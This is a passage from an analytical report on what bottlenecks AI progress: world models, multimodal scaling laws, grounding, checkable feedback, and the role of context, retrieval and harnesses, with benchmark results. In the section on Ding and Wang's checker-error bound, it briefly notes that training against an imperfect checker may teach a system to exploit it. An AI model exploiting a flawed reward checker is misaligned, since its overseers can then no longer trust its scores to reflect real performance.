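More recent work has reduced the computation that world models need. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and colleagues released in March 2026, has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times as fast as world models built on large pre-trained networks and performs competitively on several simulated control tasks. These experiments show that the method is practical on a small scale, but they do not show whether it will improve with size as reliably as language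 models have.

### Training on several modalities together

Instead of using LeCun's approach, developers can turn images or speech into tokens and train one transformer on all the data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) studied this method with over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, code and descriptions of molecules. The models had between 8 million and 30 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens.

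They found that two modalities can either compete or help each other. Their law for a model trained on two of them has this form:

mixed loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C is the most that the modalities can gain from each other. Speech and text, for instance, can gain because they share vocabulary and grammar. The last two terms measure how much the modalities hinder each other by competing for the same parameters and training. These terms shrink as the number of parameters, N, and the amount of data, D, increase. All the constants depend on the pair of modalities and are separate from those in the Chinchilla formula.

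Suppose C is 0.10 for some pair. If the penalty from competition is 0.15 in a small model, training on both modalities makes the model worse by 0.05. If the penalty falls to 0.06 in a larger model, mixed training improves it by 0.04. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested their law by training a 30-billion-parameter speech and text model, which clearly outperformed comparable models trained on speech or text alone. An experiment that finds interference in small models may therefore underestimate how much mixed training would help large ones.

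*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor et al., 2025) compares ways to combine images and text. The researchers trained 457 models of up to about 4 billion parameters on images with captions, documents that mix pictures and text, and text alone. Some models used late fusion, in which a separate network processes images before they are combined with text, and others used early fusion, in which one network handles both from the start. Both designs improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased, with a tenfold increase cutting the loss by about 11 per cent. Early fusion did better in smaller models and was more efficient to train.

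They also tried mixture-of-experts models, which can send image and text tokens to different sub-networks. These did significantly better than ordinary models that used the same number of parameters per token. This fits the earlier finding on competition, because separate sub-networks give each modality some parameters of its own.

Neither study shows that learning from images improves reasoning in text. Both mainly measured prediction error, and Shukor and colleagues included images in all their training mixtures. DeepSeek found that too large a share of image data weakened the language skills of its vision and language model, DeepSeek-VL (2024), and kept about 70 per cent of the training data as text. A clean test would be to train two large models on the same text, add video to the training of only one, and compare them on written problems in physics and mathematics.

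The benefit of another modality also depends on the task. A model needs images to read an X-ray, but it is much less clear that pictures would help it prove a theorem in algebra. That uncertainty matters more than the X-ray example for the claim that modality limits intelligence in general.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

The strongest claim, that understanding is impossible without seeing and acting, depends on what gives words their meaning. Grounding is the connection between symbols and what they stand for. A person can ground the word "heavy" by lifting things. A program could ground the word "error" by running code and seeing it fail. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that the second kind of grounding is enough for intelligence.

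They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They think all of these except prediction require grounding, since language models can predict without it. A system needs an external standard to tell good outcomes from bad, and it has to act and observe the results to learn what causes what. But a digital environment with consistent rules can supply both the standard and the results, so none of the four properties requires a body.

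For example, they imagine a language model on a server whose goal is to earn a certain amount of money online. It can write files, build its own tools and ask a cooperative person to carry out tasks such as identity checks. It could sell software repairs, compare the income from different kinds of work and do more of whatever paid best. It would have no body, but payments and customers' replies would give it grounding.

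Ma and Narayanan's argument is theoretical, with no experiment, and depends heavily on their definition of intelligence, which treats physical intuition as unnecessary. That may be reasonable for an online trader, but a superintelligence has to beat large organizations at almost everything people care about, including designing engines and laboratory experiments. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, and that AI will probably first become intelligent through embodied systems. They reject the claim that a body is necessary in principle, but their position is compatible with a body making learning more efficient.

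Systems trained mainly on text have also achieved more than LeCun expected. In his 2024 slides, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good at. By 2026, he was citing their success in mathematics and coding to show how odd it is that robots lag behind. He still claims that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, but the evidence for this now comes only from the physical world.

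One of his 2024 arguments has aged especially badly. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model got one token in 10,000 wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct 37 per cent of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. Yet AI systems have since translated a program of 500,000 lines, which takes millions of tokens. The formula applies only if errors are permanent, but a system that runs its own code can find and correct mistakes.

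These results don't prove that text alone is enough. Many leading models now train on images as well, and most of their best results come from fields where a computer can check the answer. Their success may be due as much to feedback from those checks as to the text.

### Whether checkable feedback matters more

In *Grounded Scaling*, Liang Ding and Xintong Wang of Alibaba build on the importance of feedback, arguing that AI developers are running out of outside confirmation that text is true, rather than text itself. They use "grounding" more narrowly than Ma and Narayanan, to mean a supply of facts about the world that an independent source can verify, such as whether a payment cleared or a part met its specification. More compute helps a system learn from such facts but can't create them.

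They think commercial supply networks are an especially good source, because buying and selling produce verified outcomes without anyone paying for labels. A simulator can only produce situations that its designers allowed for. They estimate that the payments company Stripe alone handles one million to ten million verifiable payments a day, while the largest collections of human preferences used to train models contain about 100,000 comparisons. They acknowledge that most payment records carry little detail. A cleared payment shows that someone bought a part, but not why the part was good.

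Reliable information also matters when a system acts. Ding and Wang consider an AI buyer that has to complete six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If the information it receives is correct at each step with probability δ (delta), and one mistake ruins the purchase, its chance of success is δ⁶. That is 53 per cent when δ is 0.9 and 26 per cent when it is 0.8. This is the same arithmetic as LeCun's formula, applied to the environment instead of the model, and it has the same weakness of assuming that mistakes can't be corrected. If the buyer can detect a mistake and retry the step once, its chance of success at δ = 0.9 rises to 94 per cent. Ding and Wang discuss retries but think time and cost will limit them.

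They also calculate how much an unreliable checker can distort the average reward. Suppose rewards lie between −C and C, and ε measures how far the checker's reported outcomes diverge from the true ones. The checker's average reward can then differ from the true average by at most C√(2ε). With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.2. More training against the same checker doesn't remove this gap, and may teach the system to exploit it.

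These formulas are sound under their assumptions, but they don't establish that commercial data would make AI more capable. Ding and Wang report no experiment. They propose training three otherwise identical models, one on verified commercial data, one on simulations and one on model-generated text. They accept that their hypothesis would be weaker if the model trained on commercial data did no better than the others. They also work for a company that runs large online marketplaces, the kind of environment they recommend.

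Their paper also doesn't compare checkable feedback with different kinds of input. One of their conditions for a good environment is that it include many modalities, with engineering drawings, three-dimensional designs and data on materials as well as text. AlphaZero is better evidence that feedback can matter more, because its only input was board positions and it learned from which side won.

Outside games, software and formal mathematics, checking an answer often requires a sensor. For example, text alone isn't enough to check whether a metal designed by an AI system is stronger than existing ones. Someone has to make the metal, pull it until it breaks and record the force. The system could receive the result as a single number, but a physical instrument would first have to measure it.

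## The case that missing or misread context is the limit

An instrument can measure the strength of a new metal, but an AI system can't use the result until it appears in the system's context. People who see context as the limit think many failures of capable models start with a fact that is missing from the context or misused.

Qiu, a computer scientist at Fudan University, makes the fullest case for this view. He presents what he calls the context bottleneck as one of several possible bottlenecks, including the model's knowledge, its reasoning and the way people specify its goals. Only experiments can show which of them limits a particular system, and his position paper reports no new experiments. He accepts that a separate research programme on context would lose its purpose if putting more resources into context brought no improvement while the model and its decision-time compute stayed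 fixed.

### Three budgets and four failures

Qiu's three budgets are for training, decision-time compute and context. The context budget covers the infrastructure that finds information, puts it into a usable form, selects what the model receives and stores what it may need later. Some work draws on more than one budget. When a model searches a company's files, choosing the search terms uses decision-time compute, while the search engine and its index fall under the context budget.

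Context is a separate resource because reasoning can't replace a missing observation. A model could reason for an hour about how many bolts are left in a warehouse, but it would still need the stock record or a fresh count.

Even when the relevant facts are on record, four kinds of failure can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant whether a patient can take penicillin, and the patient is allergic to it. In an availability failure, the only record of the allergy is at another clinic, whose files the assistant can't open. In a fidelity failure, a program shortens the record to "no serious conditions" before the assistant receives it. In a selection failure, the assistant has access to an accurate record, but its software sends the model only the ten most recent pages, and the allergy is on an older one. In a utilization failure, the model receives the right page and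 recommends penicillin anyway.

Each failure needs a different repair. Giving a model permission to open the other clinic's files won't help if it ignores what it reads. Qiu traces availability, fidelity and selection failures mostly to the infrastructure, and says that utilization depends strongly on the model. But the infrastructure affects utilization too, because a model may overlook a fact deep in a long prompt but use it when the harness puts it at the top.

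An AI system's own account of why it failed can be misleading. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a way to trace the failures of agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. It distinguishes insufficient context from a "context miss", in which an agent either reports that information is missing although an earlier message contains it, or reaches a firm conclusion without citing any evidence from its context. A programmer who believed a mistaken report of missing information would add a document the agent already had.

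### What a piece of context is worth

In symbols, Qiu's measure of the value of a context c against a baseline b, which the experimenter has to declare in advance, is

V(c; b) = E[U | c] − E[U | b]

U is the usefulness of the result and E is the average of U over many attempts. Suppose U is 1 when a coding assistant's program works and 0 when it fails. The assistant succeeds 30 per cent of the time with no files, 65 per cent with the company's whole code repository, and 70 per cent with only the file that specifies the library version. Providing only the version file therefore raises E by 0.40 compared with providing no files, but by 0.05 compared with providing the whole repository. A claim that some context "adds 40 points" means little unless readers know the baseline.

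Dividing the credit between several pieces of context is harder. If two files name the same version, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each appears worthless even though together they add 0.40. Qiu suggests averaging over the orders in which the files could be added. Whichever file comes first adds 0.40 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.20.

The experimenter also has to change the context deliberately. Comparing tasks that happened to come with long or short contexts wouldn't work, because people may supply more documents for harder tasks. The documents could then appear to cause failures even if they made failures less common.

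### A coding agent at work

Qiu groups the work of context infrastructure into five operations: acquire, represent, deliver, evaluate and persist. Coding agents such as Claude Code, ChatGPT Codex and Cursor perform all five. Suppose one of these agents has to repair the program in the earlier example, which crashed after a library update.

The agent first gathers information by searching the repository, reading files and running the program to see the error. If it doesn't have permission to read the version file, a larger context window won't help.

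The harness then has to represent what the agent found. When it divides a long file into pieces, it keeps each function whole, because a cut inside a function could separate a command from the condition that controls it. It also records every command the agent ran, the output, and a code showing whether the command succeeded, since a plain transcript might lose these details.

Before each step, the harness gives the model some of this material. For this repair, the version file, the error message and the faulty function matter far more than thousands of unrelated files. Long sessions outgrow the context window, so the harness also has to shorten earlier steps. Cursor does this with a summarizing method trained with rewards for completing the task. Some harnesses give side jobs such as code review to a sub-agent, so its messages stay out of the main agent's context.

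The agent evaluates the repair by running the program's tests. Test failures are quick and easy to get, and they often show which change caused the problem. The programmer's decision to accept or reject the new code is a better signal, but a rarer one.

Finally, the agent can record the new library version in a project file, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads. The next session will start with that fact even though none of the model's parameters have changed. But if the maintainers release another version, the note will be out of date and could cause the next crash.

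Mistakes can persist in the same way. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for tea in an early Pokémon game. Gemini was playing the original, in which the player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the guard wants tea. Breunig calls this context poisoning, in which a false statement enters the context and the model can't get past it. Gemini may well have picked up the idea of the tea from training on text about the remake, so bad data and bad context probably both contributed.

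Coding is an unusually favourable case, as Qiu acknowledges. The information is digital, a developer can replay the agent's steps, and tests can check the result automatically. Work such as negotiation or mental-health support has no test that is as easy to run. Better context might still help there, but the benefit would be hard to prove.

### How the bottleneck moves

An invented example shows why the context view can be right about one system and wrong about the next. Suppose a task succeeds only if the system has the right information, uses it correctly and has enough skill to do the rest. It has the information with probability 0.6. When it does, it uses the information correctly with probability 0.8, and when it has done both, its skill is adequate with probability 0.9. The chance of success is

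0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432

| What the developer perfects | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.432 |
| Information | 0.72 |
| Correct use | 0.54 |
| Skill | 0.48 |
| Information and correct use | 0.90 |
| Information and skill | 0.80 |
| Correct use and skill | 0.60 |

Information is the first bottleneck, because perfecting it raises success from 43 to 72 per cent, far more than perfecting either skill or correct use would. Correct use is the next bottleneck, since perfecting it raises success to 90 per cent, while perfecting skill instead would raise it only to 80 per cent. After that, skill is the only weakness left. A company that reached 72 per cent by organizing its records might decide to organize them further, but this would not raise its success rate.

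Economists use the term "O-ring process", after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, for a process that one weak part can ruin. In a report on how businesses use its Claude models, Anthropic suggests that similar forces help explain why companies use AI heavily for a few tasks and hardly at all for most. Reasoning too hard for the model, data the company can't reach or a missing regulatory approval could each rule out a task.

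The calculation assumes that any one failure ruins the task, which rules out lucky guesses, and that repairing one factor leaves the others unchanged. But suppose a harness adds hundreds of documents, which raises the probability of having the right information to 0.9, and the clutter lowers the probability of using it correctly to 0.5. The probability of success then falls to 0.405. The best factor to improve also depends on cost. If the same sum could either raise the probability of having the right information to only 0.65 or make skill perfect, spending it on skill would give a success probability of 0.48, compared with 0.468 for information.

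The result can also depend on whether correct use counts as part of the context or part of the model. With the two values swapped, so that information is 0.8 and correct use is 0.6, the chance of success is still 0.432. If correct use counts as context, perfect context would raise that chance to 0.90, and a perfect model would raise it to 0.48. If correct use counts as part of the model, perfect context would raise it to 0.54, and a perfect model to 0.80. This report includes correct use in "interpreted context", but better training may be the best way to improve it. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether context was the limit, because they classify correct use differently.

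### Why training can't supply it all in advance

Some facts don't exist yet when a model is trained. A model that finished training this morning can't have been trained on the number of seats left on a flight this afternoon, and retraining it every hour would be far too expensive.

AI developers rarely have access to private facts. TechRadar's *Context, not compute, will define the next generation of intelligence* advises business leaders not to wait for GPT-6, because no model, however capable, will ever be trained on their private data. GPT-6 has since arrived, and most companies' files remain private. But the claim that no model will ever be trained on them is too strong, because a company can pay to train a model further on its own records.

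Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, doubts that AI developers will train dedicated models for many customers. According to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he thinks a single business's needs are too small to justify one. He sees more opportunity in systems that extract context from businesses and feed it to general models. Training a model on a business's data also makes access to that data harder to control. A harness can check whether an employee is allowed to see a salary file before opening it, but a model that has learned the salaries might reveal them to anyone who asks.

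Tacit knowledge is a different problem, because people have it but haven't written it down. Anthropic gives the example of a sales strategy for an important customer. The seller's database holds some of what a model would need, but account managers, marketers and people outside the company know the rest. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write documentation for software users, similarly suggests that the agents sometimes fail because they can't infer readers' unstated goals.

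Unwritten knowledge is as much a problem for context infrastructure as for training, since no search engine can retrieve it. Somebody has to write it down, or the system has to ask or watch the people who have it. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* suggests that a model could store tacit knowledge in a learned cache of the keys and values that attention uses, instead of as text, and could use its downtime to connect new information from its recent work. The result would look a lot like continual learning, even though the parameters would stay the same.

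Anthropic has some indirect evidence that complex work needs more context. It analysed a million business requests from August 2025 and found that, across kinds of task, each 1 per cent increase in input length went with a 0.38 per cent increase in output length. Tasks with twice as much output therefore had about six times as much input. Customers pay for every token, so they have a reason to leave out anything the model doesn't need. Anthropic concludes that access to information might constrain complex uses of AI more than the model's ability does. However, this is a correlation, and output length is a rough measure of complexity. Translating a long book, for example, involves a long input and a long output but may require very little background information.

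### More tokens are not always better context

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to give a model private or recent documents. A program splits the documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It turns the user's question into a list of numbers the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds those passages to the prompt.

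The TechRadar article objects that a similar passage may not be relevant. A search through a contract may return the clause that most resembles the question but miss a definition, many pages away, that changes what the clause means. The article recommends storing information as a graph, which records the links between things, so that a search for the clause would also find the definition.

This selection still matters with larger context windows, because a long context can include irrelevant facts that influence an answer and documents that contradict each other. Breunig recalls that people began to say RAG was dead in 2024, when Gemini 1.5 raised the limit from about 128,000 tokens to a million. They hoped to put everything in the window and let the model pick out the relevant parts.

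*SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on building personal AI agents, argues that the ratio of relevant to irrelevant material matters more than the size of the context window. If a task depends on 2,000 tokens, they make up 20 per cent of a 10,000-token prompt but 0.2 per cent of a million-token one. The software company Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, according to a passage quoted in the research notes *long context*.

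Models can fail even when the context is fairly short and contains everything they need. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,899 tasks that they could solve only by learning from the context provided. Experts wrote the tasks and the 500 contexts, which were full of material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an imaginary drone system. The models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. A model tested without the contexts solved less than 1 per cent, so the information was essential but usually not enough.

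The average input was about 10,400 tokens, so a small context window can't explain most of these failures. Dou and colleagues found that models often ignored what was in the context. The models did worst when they had to work out a rule from experimental data or simulate an unfamiliar environment, solving 11.8 per cent of these tasks. They date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But the results are strong evidence that supplying information and getting a model to interpret it are separate problems.

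A better harness didn't solve the problem either. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve context methods on the same tasks and found that they did little better than giving the model the full context. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, found that web search and background material brought only modest gains. It concluded that the agents' main difficulty was turning knowledge into hypotheses they could test.

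### Who makes the case

The practical side of this work is usually called context engineering. In *Context Engineering 2.0*, Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025) define it as designing how a system collects, stores, manages and uses context to perform its task better. They trace it back to the 1990s, when programmers had to translate people's intentions into menus, fixed formats and simple sensor readings. People can often fill in what a speaker leaves out, but computers were much worse at it, so programmers had to do that work in advance.

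*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, whose context keeps changing as they work. It attributes failures to causes such as conflicting instructions, outdated memory and trusted material mixed with untrusted material. A developer who examined only the model could miss these causes.

Some advocates would profit if companies spent more on context. The TechRadar article recommends graph databases, and its author is the founder and chief executive of Neo4j, which sells one. Chroma makes a database for retrieval. Breunig co-founded a start-up that works on systems built from several AI components, and is editing a handbook of context engineering. Anthropic charges customers for each token of context they send. The argument may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to prefer controlled comparisons to the advocates' advice.

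Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, takes a more mixed position. At a panel in January, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that most consumers don't need a much stronger model, and that a company like Tencent can often serve them better with "additional context". He thought businesses would keep benefiting from stronger models. If the best model can do eight or nine of an employee's ten daily tasks and a weaker one can do five or six, the weaker one also creates extra work, because nobody knows in advance which tasks it will get wrong. Tencent has a commercial interest here too, since it runs very large consumer services. Yao and Qiu both co-authored the *CL-bench* paper, so their views aren't fully independent.

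### Whether better models will make context methods obsolete

The bitter lesson suggests that hand-built context methods won't last. Programmers now write rules for splitting documents, ordering passages and summarizing old messages, much as earlier researchers wrote rules about chess or speech. If general learning methods overtook the earlier rules, they should overtake the new ones too. When Breunig proposed his handbook, a publisher asked how anyone could know it wouldn't be obsolete in a few weeks.

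Models have already begun to take over some of the work of managing context. *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026) describes a small model trained by reinforcement learning to decide what to keep in the context of a larger model, whose parameters stay frozen. Programmers would otherwise write fixed rules for this. Hua and colleagues expect the effort people spend on context to keep falling as machines become more intelligent. They speculate that superhuman systems would build contexts for people and point out needs those people hadn't expressed.

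Qiu accepts much of this. He predicts that as models improve, hand-built ways of selecting and formatting information will often lose value. But he expects systems that obtain and store current facts to keep their value wherever a task depends on those facts. A model a thousand times as capable would still need to look up today's stock level. Researchers could test the prediction by giving small and large models the same improvements in selection and in access. If he is right, better selection should help the large models less than the small ones, but better access should still help both.

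Breunig replies instead that people are intelligent and still struggle to give each other clear instructions, so he expects clear and consistent instructions to remain a challenge however good AI gets. The comparison is fair, but a good colleague asks what an unclear instruction means, and a better model could do the same. Current training may discourage this. Qiu notes that a model rewarded only for its final answer gets no separate credit for asking a useful question along the way.

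Qiu's reply is convincing about access to facts, but it doesn't show that people will have to build that access by hand. A capable enough agent could connect itself to a database, request permission to read a file or interview the account managers. The remaining limits would be facts that people refuse to share and facts that nobody has discovered yet. Permission matters a great deal for ordinary office work, but a system trying to invent a better battery is more likely to need undiscovered facts, which it would have to find by running experiments.

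## Whether better context can replace a better model

If a missing fact is all that holds a system back, a small model that has the fact should do as well as a large one that lacks it. Researchers can test this by comparing the gain from better context with the gain from a better model. The results depend on how the model must use the information.

### Looking facts up instead of learning them

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, gave language models access to a searchable collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, along with books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and code. For each question, a small search model picked the three best-matching 256-word passages and added them to the prompt. The team varied the size and contents of the collection without changing the parameters of the models that answered.

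Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters got these percentages right:

| Test | No library | Wikipedia only | Full library |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search-engine queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On the first two tests, a library of less than 100 billion tokens was enough for this model to beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the newer Llama 3 8B, neither of which had a library. This is the clearest evidence that context can replace a better model.

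On MMLU and MedQA, the library never raised a smaller model's score above a larger one's. These tests need more reasoning, but Shao and colleagues also suspect that the library lacked the right textbooks and medical papers, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A library of books alone gave a score of 39.8 per cent on MedQA, slightly higher than the full library did, so the choice of text mattered. On Natural Questions, Wikipedia alone worked as well as a library at least 45 times its size, because the test's reference answers come from Wikipedia.

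The OLMo family of models had more and better training data than the Pythia family. With the library, both families improved at a similar rate on the factual tests as their training compute grew. On MMLU and MedQA, Pythia scored close to chance even with the library and 12 billion parameters, while OLMo consistently benefited from the library. Models seem to learn early in training how to find an answer in a passage, but they need more or better training before they can reason with what they find.

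Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, while reading a token takes about two. The search model has only 177 million parameters, so indexing a token for the library takes less than a hundredth of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on it. But Shao and colleagues compared only training compute, and the three passages add about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. By the same rough estimate, the 7-billion-parameter model with a library uses more compute per question than the 13-billion-parameter model without one, unless the original prompt is longer than about 1,200 tokens. This estimate excludes the compute used for searching. The library might therefore save a company money over a few thousand questions but lose money over billions.

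### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer can also use tokens for things other than documents. In *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used the same model throughout, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and varied how they used its input token budget. They could add documents, add worked examples of answering questions from documents, or let the model break a question into up to five steps and search again at each one. The budget counted every token the model read across all the steps.

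Extra steps help when one search can't find everything. Suppose someone asks where a film's director was born. The first search may find pages that name the director but don't give a birthplace. A model that works in steps can get the name from those pages, then search for the person.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the best accuracy at each budget was:

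| Input tokens allowed | Documents only | Documents and examples | Documents, examples and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 46.5% | 50.5% | 43.8% |
| 32,000 | 48.0% | 51.4% | 56.8% |
| 128,000 | 48.4% | 53.1% | 74.6% |
| 1 million | – | 53.3% | 76.4% |
| 5 million | – | – | 76.9% |

With documents alone, raising the budget eightfold added only 2 percentage points. The step-by-step method did worst with the smallest budget but gained 31 points over the same increase. It also did better on the other three sets of questions at 128,000 tokens, though by much less on one. Beyond a million tokens, the gains were small or disappeared.

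When the search returned about a thousand documents, it found nearly all the relevant ones, but the model's answers were best with between 100 and 500. Beyond that, the extra documents seem to have distracted the model more than they helped.

Yue and colleagues fitted a formula for choosing the best mix. If P is the share of correct answers, then

log(P / (1 − P)) ≈ (a₁ + b₁i₁) log k + (a₂ + b₂i₂) log m + a₃ log n + c

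The mix consists of k documents, m examples and n steps. i₁ is how much a single document improves performance on this kind of question, and i₂ is how much a single example improves it. The other letters are constants fitted to a particular model. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10. When the team fitted the constants on three sets of questions and used them to choose a mix for the fourth, the results reached 96.6 per cent of the best performance they found.

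The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of context, because a model that takes several steps also does more reasoning. The third column therefore reflects both better information and more decision-time compute. The scores are also somewhat inflated, since the team tried many mixes on the same questions and reported the best one. The team fitted the formula's constants for only one model, so it can't be used to estimate how many documents would make up for using a weaker one.

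### A scaling law that includes context

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, put the model and its context into the same formula:

score = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × penalty

C is the training compute and n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of task and unrelated to those in the Chinchilla formula. Each bracket rises from 0 towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. The penalty sharply lowers the score if the prompt is too long for the context window.

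Multiplying the brackets means that each input limits how much the other can raise the score. If the compute bracket is 0.4 and the context bracket is 0.5, the predicted score is 0.2. Perfect context would double it to 0.4, the highest score possible with that compute bracket. With a compute bracket of 0.8, the same improvement in context would add 0.4 instead of 0.2.

The team fitted the formula to twelve versions of Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters and context windows of about 4,000 to 131,000 tokens. The context consisted of up to 511 worked examples of arithmetic, common-sense reasoning or translation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average prediction error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation. When the team fitted the formula without prompts longer than 10,000 tokens and then used it to predict the results for those prompts, the errors were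 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006, respectively.

Predictions for other models were less reliable. The small Gemma 2 2B scored 0.26 higher than predicted on common sense, although the formula came within about 0.03 of the true score on all three tasks for Llama 2 70B, which used about five times as much training compute as the largest model in the fit. The twelve original models differed by only about a factor of two in compute, so they provide little basis for predicting how today's largest models would behave.

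The good fit is also weaker evidence than it may seem that compute and context reinforce each other. Montgomery and colleagues multiplied the brackets because they expected this relationship, and another formula might fit the same scores. Worked examples are also a narrow kind of context. The first few show a model what sort of answer to give and later ones mostly repeat that, whereas one line in a patient's allergy record can change the whole decision.

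### Whether models use what they receive

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues showed that models answered questions best when the relevant document was near the beginning or end of the prompt and worse when it was in the middle. Shao's and Yue's teams both placed the best matches closest to the question.

In many searches through long texts, a model can find the answer by looking for words from the question. Another early test, *NoLiMa* (2025), removed this clue. A question might ask which character has been to Dresden when the text says only that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Most models did far worse in long texts than in short ones, even though the relevant sentence gave the same information in both.

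Developers can enlarge a model's context window without making the model good at using it. Montgomery and colleagues tested their 13-billion-parameter model with the largest window on a standard set of search tasks. It scored 82 per cent with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 16 per cent with prompts of about 131,000, even though prompts of both lengths fitted in the window.

Newer models handle long prompts much better than these old ones, but they still differ widely in how much they get from the same text. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests whether models understand online discussion threads. With the full thread in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 per cent, GPT-5 58.3 per cent and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 42.0 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised Claude Opus 4.7's average to 66.7 per cent but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's to 39.9 per cent.

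A newer model wasn't always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.7 per cent and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.4 per cent, though step-by-step reasoning closed most of the gap. The averages don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the length of the threads and how much from working out what people meant by their comments. But every model was given the same threads, so the differences between them can't be due to missing information.

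### Learning new rules from the context

CL-bench, the test by Dou and colleagues, examines this more directly. Models can succeed on it only by learning from the context. To keep models from relying on what they had learned in training, the experts who wrote it invented material, such as a programming language with its own grammar. They also altered real facts and definitions, so that a model's existing knowledge could mislead it, and chose obscure or very recent documents. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write.

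The information a model needs is nearly always in the task or context. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* traced 95.5 per cent of the marking criteria it examined to one of these, and found that 71.6 per cent were stated explicitly. It judged that only 0.4 per cent could not be worked out from the material.

Some models still got much more out of the same contexts than others. In the first results, from February 2026, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 13.2 per cent. Only one model was tested without the contexts, and it scored close to zero. If the others would have done the same, the contexts raised GPT-5.1's score by nearly twice as much as DeepSeek V3.2's.

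The low scores exaggerate how little the models learned, because a model can understand most of a context and still get a very low score. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a model has to meet every one to get credit. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, it would solve only about 17 per cent of tasks, almost exactly the average that Dou and colleagues found. This calculation is a simplification, since the criteria aren't independent and some tasks have many more than others.

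For example, the context in one task is a manual for an imaginary fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and asks the model to use a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that the command was not in the manual and refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and did not specify which drone to send. The response met two of the four criteria.

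More reasoning helped only a little, raising the share of tasks GPT-5.1 solved from 21.2 per cent at low effort to 23.7 per cent at high effort. Better models tended to overlook less of the context, but each of the ten models misapplied it in at least 60 per cent of its failed answers. The later GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1 per cent of the tasks. Dou and colleagues found that it often lost track of chains of cause and effect in long contexts and broke rules stated in the material.

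These contexts are also tidier than most real ones, because an expert has already gathered everything the model needs. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities, which are closer to what an office assistant would have to interpret.

### One model in two harnesses

The largest recent effect of changing how a system manages its context was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and a model scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games leave out the cultural knowledge models usually rely on. Facts memorized in training should therefore help little.

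In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which carries Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long conversation to save space.

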